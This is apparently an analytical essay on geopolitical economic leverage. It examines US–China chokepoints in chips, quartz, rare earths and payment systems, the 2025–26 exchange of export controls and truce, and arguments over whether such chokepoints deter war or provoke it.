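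High-purity quartz is a possible source of leverage that no state has used. Wafer makers melt silicon in quartz crucibles, and impurities in the quartz would contaminate the silicon. Most of the quartz pure enough for this comes from mines around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. Hurricane Helene stopped the mines in September 2024, but they restarted within weeks and chip production continued, partly because crucible makers had stocks. A year-long stoppage could have disrupted chip production far more.

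The mines are on US territory, and export laws let the US government restrict their sales. It has not used this power against China, whose solar industry also needs the quartz. The government may not think a ban worth the risk of retaliation, and a ban would encourage China to develop the deposits it announced in 2025, so American officials could reasonably prefer to keep a ban as a threat.

### Can ordinary chips be a hub?

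Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips that switch currents and protect circuits, many of which cost only a few cents. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take powers over Nexperia, saying it feared Wingtech would move technology and production out of Europe. A Dutch court then suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive. On 4 October China blocked exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan.

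The company manufactured most of its wafers in Germany and Britain but sent about 70 per cent of its output to China for packaging. Within weeks carmakers were running short of chips. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico and cut it elsewhere in North America. Other firms, including Infineon and Onsemi, make similar chips, but they could not raise output immediately, and a carmaker has to test a replacement before using it in brakes or airbags.

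China began to exempt some exports in early November, and the Dutch minister suspended the order on 19 November. This looks like successful coercion, but the United States and China had by then reached a wider truce, so the car-chip shortage was not the only pressure. The concession was also incomplete, because the court's measures against the chief executive stayed in place.

China's control was also weaker than the shortage suggested. In late October, Nexperia's Dutch management stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, saying the plant there had not paid for them. These chips passed through both the European factories and the Chinese plant, so either side could stop production. The plant could look for Chinese wafers, and the Dutch side could look for packaging in Malaysia or the Philippines, where Nexperia already had factories, but both needed time.

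Ordinary chips can serve as a hub for a few months, longer than masks can, because carmakers have to approve each replacement. China has the best chance of using them this way if it acts without warning. A carmaker could remove most of the threat by storing a six-month supply of these chips, which cost a few cents each.

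## Does the asymmetry last once it has been used?

Using a hub against one country can make the hub easier to avoid, because the target and other countries begin to fear the next use and invest in alternatives. Similarly, a carmaker that ran short of Nexperia's chips in 2025 has a good reason to store more of them. Farrell and Newman, in Foreign Affairs (2025), call a system in which states use hubs this way "fundamentally unstable", because targets and even allies will disconnect, hide or retaliate.

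The first three steps are easy to document. Fishman writes that every American president this century has imposed sanctions at about twice the rate of the last. The Biden administration tried to write rules limiting sanctions to urgent security problems, but the draft shrank from 40 pages to eight, and little of substance survived. In China, Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures turned dependence on American technology from a distant worry into an urgent one. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, American sanctions shut Russian firms out of parts of the US financial system. China was not a target, but it launched its own payment system in 2015.

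In 2018 the United States cut off the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE from American parts, including Qualcomm's chips. Within weeks ZTE announced that its main business had stopped, and it survived only because Xi Jinping asked Donald Trump for a reprieve. Fishman cites this as a precedent for how the United States could make China back down. Farrell and Newman describe the threat to ZTE and the later controls on Huawei as China's "real wake-up call", after which the Communist Party set out to remove such chokepoints. Both readings seem right, since a state that convincingly shows what it can do with its hub also gives others a stronger reason to stop depending on it.

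There is less evidence for the last step, in which the hub weakens, because the network effects and lock-in that built the hub also keep most users there. But they don't keep users who have been cut off. A bank that SWIFT has disconnected has no partners left there to lose, so it will try almost any alternative. Each round of sanctions also enlarges the group that might leave together.

### When is a substitute worth paying for?

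The earlier example of a trade worth 100 a year can show when a target should prepare. The replacement route costs 30 a year more and takes two years to set up. In the five years after a cut-off, an unprepared target loses 290 and a prepared one loses 150, so being ready saves 140. Let *p* be the chance of a cut-off in a given year, *L* the amount that being ready saves, and *s* the yearly cost of keeping a substitute on standby while still using the hub. The target should pay if

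*p* × *L* > *s*

If standby costs 7 a year, it is worth paying for once the chance of a cut-off exceeds 5 per cent. Moving all the trade to the substitute costs the target 30 in every year without a cut-off, so it makes sense only if *p* × 140 is greater than (1 − *p*) × 30, where *p* is the chance of a cut-off. This requires *p* to be above about 18 per cent.

| Who decides | Chance of a cut-off each year | Saving from being ready | Expected saving | Worth 7 a year? |
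|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country that has seen no cut-offs | 2% | 140 | 2.8 | No |
| The same country after a cut-off elsewhere | 6% | 140 | 8.4 | Yes |
| A firm there that bears a seventh of the loss | 6% | 20 | 1.2 | No |
| Recent target | 20% | 140 | 28 | Yes, and a full move pays too |

The second row shows how a state can drive away a country it has never threatened. The third row helps explain why firms often keep using a foreign hub after their government becomes alarmed. Firms ignore the losses a shortage would cause their customers and suppliers, so the government has to subsidise the substitute, as the US Defense Department did with its price guarantee for MP Materials.

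The calculation leaves out an important benefit of preparing. A state has less reason to cut off a target that is ready for it, but if it sees a substitute being developed, it may act before the substitute is finished.

Departures can also lead to more departures. Fishman cites work by Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger on a "fragmentation doom loop", in which each country that leaves a shared market makes it less valuable to those who stay, so more of them leave. In Clayton and colleagues' formula, even a substitute with a tenth of the market greatly reduces the hub state's leverage.

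### What happened to the dollar?

China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS) clears payments in renminbi without Western intermediaries. Fishman counts about 1,700 participating institutions in more than 120 countries, while SWIFT had about 11,000 in 2016. The comparison is loose, because CIPS settles payments while SWIFT only carries messages, and many participants reach CIPS through another bank. China has also introduced a digital currency, the e-CNY, and extended its efforts to mBridge, a platform on which central banks can settle directly with each other.

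None of this has displaced the dollar, which is still on one side of nearly 90 per cent of foreign exchange transactions. It makes up 57 per cent of central banks' reserves, and the euro about 20 per cent. In February 2022 the G7 countries froze the reserves of Russia's central bank, which must have alarmed any government that feared a similar dispute. Yet over the next three years the dollar's share of international payments rose, at the expense of the euro, the pound and the yen.

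Fishman's explanation is that the governments behind those currencies had joined the freeze, so moving to them offered no protection. This is plausible, but American interest rates also rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, which made dollars more attractive to hold. Figures on payment shares usually come from SWIFT's own traffic, so they can miss payments that have moved to a rival.

The dollar's share is a poor measure of American leverage over China. Fishman thinks China wants CIPS as insurance, a system it could expand quickly in a crisis, and doesn't expect it to replace the dollar. This is the standby option in the calculation. A standby system handles little traffic in normal times, so it looks like a failure in the statistics even if it would greatly reduce the damage from a cut-off. CIPS would give China only part of this protection, because Chinese capital controls and weak legal protection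 make foreigners reluctant to hold renminbi.

In the longer run Fishman worries more about the euro, which is easy to exchange and has stable democratic governments behind it. European governments are also preparing to be cut off from American technology, though this hasn't happened. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle together have more than 70 per cent of the world cloud computing market. Several governments are paying for European alternatives and replacing American software in sensitive agencies.

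Finance gives mixed support to the argument that using an asymmetry erodes it. People have invested a good deal in alternatives for fear of being cut off, but most users have stayed with the existing networks. Manufacturers may be more likely to leave, since a chipmaker can switch to a substitute as soon as it works, without waiting for other firms to switch too. Investment prompted by the same fear can shorten the wait for a Chinese EUV machine but can't eliminate it.

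### The exchange of 2025

The United States and China spent much of 2025 testing each other's hubs. China had already banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, in response to the Biden administration's expanded chip controls. In April 2025 Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods, and China began requiring licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them. Within weeks Ford had temporarily closed its Explorer factory, and the arms company Raytheon was looking for another source of a mineral it needs for Tomahawk missiles.

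The United States and China agreed in May to reduce their tariffs. Fishman writes that China suspended its rare-earth restrictions in return, but the licensing requirement stayed in force, and American officials soon complained that China was approving too few licences. At the end of May the United States stopped the main suppliers of chip design software from selling to China.

In June the governments announced a "framework deal". According to Foreign Affairs, American officials later acknowledged that they had made concessions on chip controls to get rare earths for the American car industry. Sales of design software resumed in July. The administration also let Nvidia sell the H20 again, a weaker AI chip made for the Chinese market whose sale it had blocked in April.

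Another round began in September, when the Commerce Department extended its restrictions on listed Chinese companies to subsidiaries at least half owned by them. China responded in October with its rules on foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths and, AsiaOne reports, controls on some industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, each government suspended its new rules for a year, and China also suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. The United States later relaxed its controls on Nvidia's better chips, which led to the January 2026 rule on the H200.

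Fishman presents that last concession as a result of China's threat. The order of events fits, but Nvidia had lobbied hard for the sales, and Howard Lutnick's camp had its own reasons for wanting them. The June deal is better evidence that China's coercion worked, because American officials described it as an exchange. The software ban gave the United States something to offer in return, since a government can restore sales as easily as it stops them. But in exchange the United States mostly regained the supply of magnets that American firms had until March.

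### The truce up to December 2026

The truce has held, though both governments have continued to impose smaller measures on each other. In August 2026 China responded to American restrictions on its companies by tightening export controls on drones and their main components. China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026) adds that China began a security review of imported printers and copiers and put six American organisations on a countermeasures list. In September Xi visited the White House. On 9 November the two governments formally extended the truce, as Fitzgerald reports in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026).

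A week later the United States issued its rule on rented computing power. Trump left the same day for Asia, where he was due to meet Xi, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Trump also suggested that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" in relations. If so, fear of upsetting China delayed one American measure but did not prevent the much broader rule.

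China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the next day, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports. But on 24 November it extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) points out that China could have retaliated by letting the suspension run out, without announcing any new restriction.

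Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, told The Straits Times that China was showing "some patience" and still had many options. Xi also has domestic reasons to avoid a crisis before a leadership congress in 2027. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said China keeps a "re-escalation switch" in case the next American move on chips goes further. The softened MATCH Act in the American defence bill could be such a move. An American investigation into Chinese overcapacity, due to finish by the end of the year, could also strain the truce by leading to new tariffs. Trump and Xi have another chance to settle these disputes at the G20 summit in Florida in December.

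### Does a second hub restore symmetry?

When each rival controls a hub, their losses can become balanced again. In the earlier example, the prospect of retaliation raised the cost of carrying out a threat from 5 to 85. If both governments face a cost that high, neither has much reason to act first.

That balance doesn't make the networks themselves more even. A second clearing house protected the five banks because any bank could use it in place of the first. Chips and rare earths can't replace each other in this way, so a country that loses Chinese magnets can't build motors with American processors instead. The second hub therefore exposes other countries to coercion by a second government without giving them an alternative supplier. In June 2025 Mercedes and BMW worried about magnets as much as their American competitors did, and Farrell and Newman think China was squeezing Europe partly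 to discourage it from siding with the United States.

Analysts also disagree about whether the two rivals are balanced. The economist Adam Posen argued in April 2025 that China has "escalation dominance", meaning it can answer any American economic weapon with a stronger one. He thinks the United States should seek détente until it depends less on Chinese goods. Fishman replies that refining rare earths is expensive and dirty but well within the reach of other countries, whereas the dollar, advanced chip technology and jet engines are much harder to replace.

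Posen and Fishman may both be right, over different periods. Most American controls work slowly because Chinese factories and data centres can keep using the machines and chips they already have, but a car factory can run out of magnets in weeks. In a dispute that lasts a few months, the faster restriction probably matters more, which would help explain why the United States gave ground in 2025. Some American cut-offs also work fast when the target needs a steady flow of parts, as ZTE did.

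The balance is also likely to shift, because each government is paying to replace what the other controls. The government that expects to lose its hub first has some reason to use it early.

### The economic security dilemma

Farrell, Newman and the political scientist Yeling Tan took up this problem in a Foreign Affairs article in October 2026, which Farrell summarises on his blog. They argue that most large powers now share a "chokepoint view" of the world economy, which holds that a government should control as many chokepoints as it can and deny them to its adversaries. This view leads officials to focus on their own leverage and neglect what happens when many countries build up leverage at once.

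The result is a version of the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed in military affairs. One country acts to protect itself, others feel threatened and respond in kind, and everyone ends up less safe. David Bulman and Matt Ferchen have separately called this the economic security dilemma. In the calculation above, each new export-control law raises the other country's estimate of *p*. That country then pays for substitutes and probably passes its own law, which raises the first country's estimate of *p*.

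Quah (2025), in *Correlating Economic National Security*, finds something similar in an economic model. Worries about national security have little effect until they pass a tipping point, after which their effect grows. Governments can then face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by protecting itself whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. In the model, other countries can help reduce the damage.

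Europe's experience suggests that one side can't escape the dilemma by holding back. The European Union has an "anti-coercion instrument" that would let it restrict access to its market, but the process is slow and needs member states' approval. Other governments therefore doubt the EU will ever use it, and China and the United States have both kept pressuring Europe.

Restraint would have to be mutual, and in 2025 Farrell and Newman called for détente and arms control. Arms control would be hard to verify, because a rival can't count the export licences a ministry might refuse next year the way it can count missiles. The suspensions agreed by China and the United States are a primitive form of arms control that either government could end quickly.

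Some protective measures are less threatening than others. A stockpile or a spare refinery mainly reduces a country's own losses, while a new licensing system gives it something to threaten others with. *The Age of Strategic Exclusion* (Gill-Tiney, 2026) draws a similar distinction between becoming more resilient and shutting others out. The difference isn't absolute, because a country with a full stockpile also has less to lose by starting a dispute.

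Gill-Tiney studied disputes involving rising powers between 1816 and 2010. When a state tried to dominate a smaller state or territory and exclude other major powers, the probability of violent conflict with one of those powers rose from 4.7 to 17 per cent. Gill-Tiney argues that rivals seldom went to war over the immediate loss alone, but also because they feared the precedent. These cases mostly concern control of territory, so they are weak evidence of how dangerous an export ban is by itself. The nearest parallel to such a ban is the American oil embargo on Japan in 1941, which was one of the reasons for Japan's attacks that December.

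### Could the chip chain deter a war?

In *The Chain of Peace*, Pham and Scholten (2026) argue the opposite, that chokepoints in chipmaking can keep the peace. They consider a large volume of trade a weak deterrent. Russia sold a great deal of energy to Europe and invaded Ukraine anyway, then found other customers. Countries can even conquer territory to secure simple goods, as Japan did when it seized Indonesian oilfields in the Second World War. Their own research finds that trade still discourages military conflict, but that what countries trade matters more than how much.

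Pham and Scholten think TSMC's chip factories protect Taiwan because they need Dutch machines, American software and Japanese chemicals, which an invader could not seize with them. If TSMC could make advanced chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, China would have a reason to invade and take the factories. The common "silicon shield" explanation, that both China and the United States would suffer if the factories stopped, is therefore incomplete in their view. They compare this reliance on foreign suppliers to a testudo, the formation in which Roman soldiers locked their shields together.

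The argument combines two deterrents. In a war, China would lose its access to the chip supply chain, and any factories it captured would be of little use without foreign supplies. Export controls weaken the first deterrent, since a country that can't buy the best chips or machines has less to lose. They leave the second mostly intact, at least until China can supply and service such factories itself.

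Pham and Scholten also discuss Dale Copeland's theory that trade discourages war only while leaders expect it to continue. A state that depends heavily on trade and expects to lose it may fight sooner. This connects their case to the security dilemma, because the same chokepoint could deter a Chinese government that expects continued access and provoke one that expects a permanent ban.

Even then, deterrence depends on why the Chinese government wants Taiwan. If its reasons are political, the prospect of useless factories may not deter it, just as a target may accept a cut-off when giving in would be worse. Chokepoints could also make war less likely while making economic coercion more common, in which case Farrell and his co-authors would be largely right, and so would Pham and Scholten.

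### Saving leverage or spending it

Fishman argues that the United States has to decide what its leverage is for. If it wants to deter an invasion of Taiwan, it should keep the threat of a cut-off in reserve and let China become more dependent on American technology, which implies selling it AI chips. If it wants to weaken China so that an invasion is less likely to succeed, it should cut off the technology now, including AI chips, because slow economic damage is of little use once a short war has begun.

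The case for acting now depends partly on how long the advantage will last. If a hub will be gone in five years whatever its owner does, leaving it unused wastes the advantage. If it would last thirty years unused but only ten once used, its owner gives up twenty years of leverage by using it. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) describes a group of writers who urge the United States to exploit its central position against China, and contrasts them with scholars who have long doubted that sanctions work. The paper belongs to a literature on CoCom, the western committee that restricted exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War.

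Some supporters of chip controls want to move quickly because they believe that the first country to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work, will gain a very large and lasting lead. *The twilight of tech unilateralism* attributes this belief to Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser; Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term; and Dario Amodei, a founder of Anthropic. If artificial general intelligence could also improve itself, losing the chip hub later would hardly matter.

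In 2025, Farrell doubted this for two reasons. He thought such systems were not close, but this objection is much weaker now because AI has advanced so quickly since then. He also thought governments would find future technologies much harder to control than Sullivan and others supposed. That doubt is still reasonable, since Chinese companies have produced many competitive models with far less computing power.

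China's government decided years ago to replace foreign lithography machines, and an American promise of restraint would probably not change its mind. But many Chinese companies would still choose Nvidia's AI chips if they could, and each one that does is one fewer customer helping Huawei improve its software. The United States therefore has more reason to save its leverage over chips than over lithography, though selling the chips also helps China develop AI in the meantime.

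Leverage also depends on whether computing power is sold or rented. A chip that China has bought keeps running after a cut-off, whereas a foreign data centre can stop serving a Chinese customer the same day. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented overseas data centres and another 7 per cent from smuggling. Rented computing power was therefore the best unused leverage the United States had in AI, and the November rule uses it up. The January rule allows some H200s to go to China permanently. The two rules fit neither of Fishman's aims well.

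Fishman also warns against tightening controls a little at a time, because the target adapts after every step. Morrison Foerster describes American chip controls since 2022 as expanding "in fits and starts", which is close to what Fishman advises against. Chinese companies therefore had several chances to stockpile machines and chips before the next restriction.

A reserve deters only if the other side believes that its owner would use it and accept the harm to itself. The Biden administration threatened Russia with "swift and severe consequences" if it invaded Ukraine, but Russia invaded anyway. In March 2026, after the closure of Hormuz pushed up oil prices, the United States tried to lower them by relaxing its sanctions on Russian oil. It also lifted sanctions on about 140 million barrels of Iranian oil while still at war with Iran. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that the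 United States would not keep up a cut-off for long if it raised prices for American consumers.
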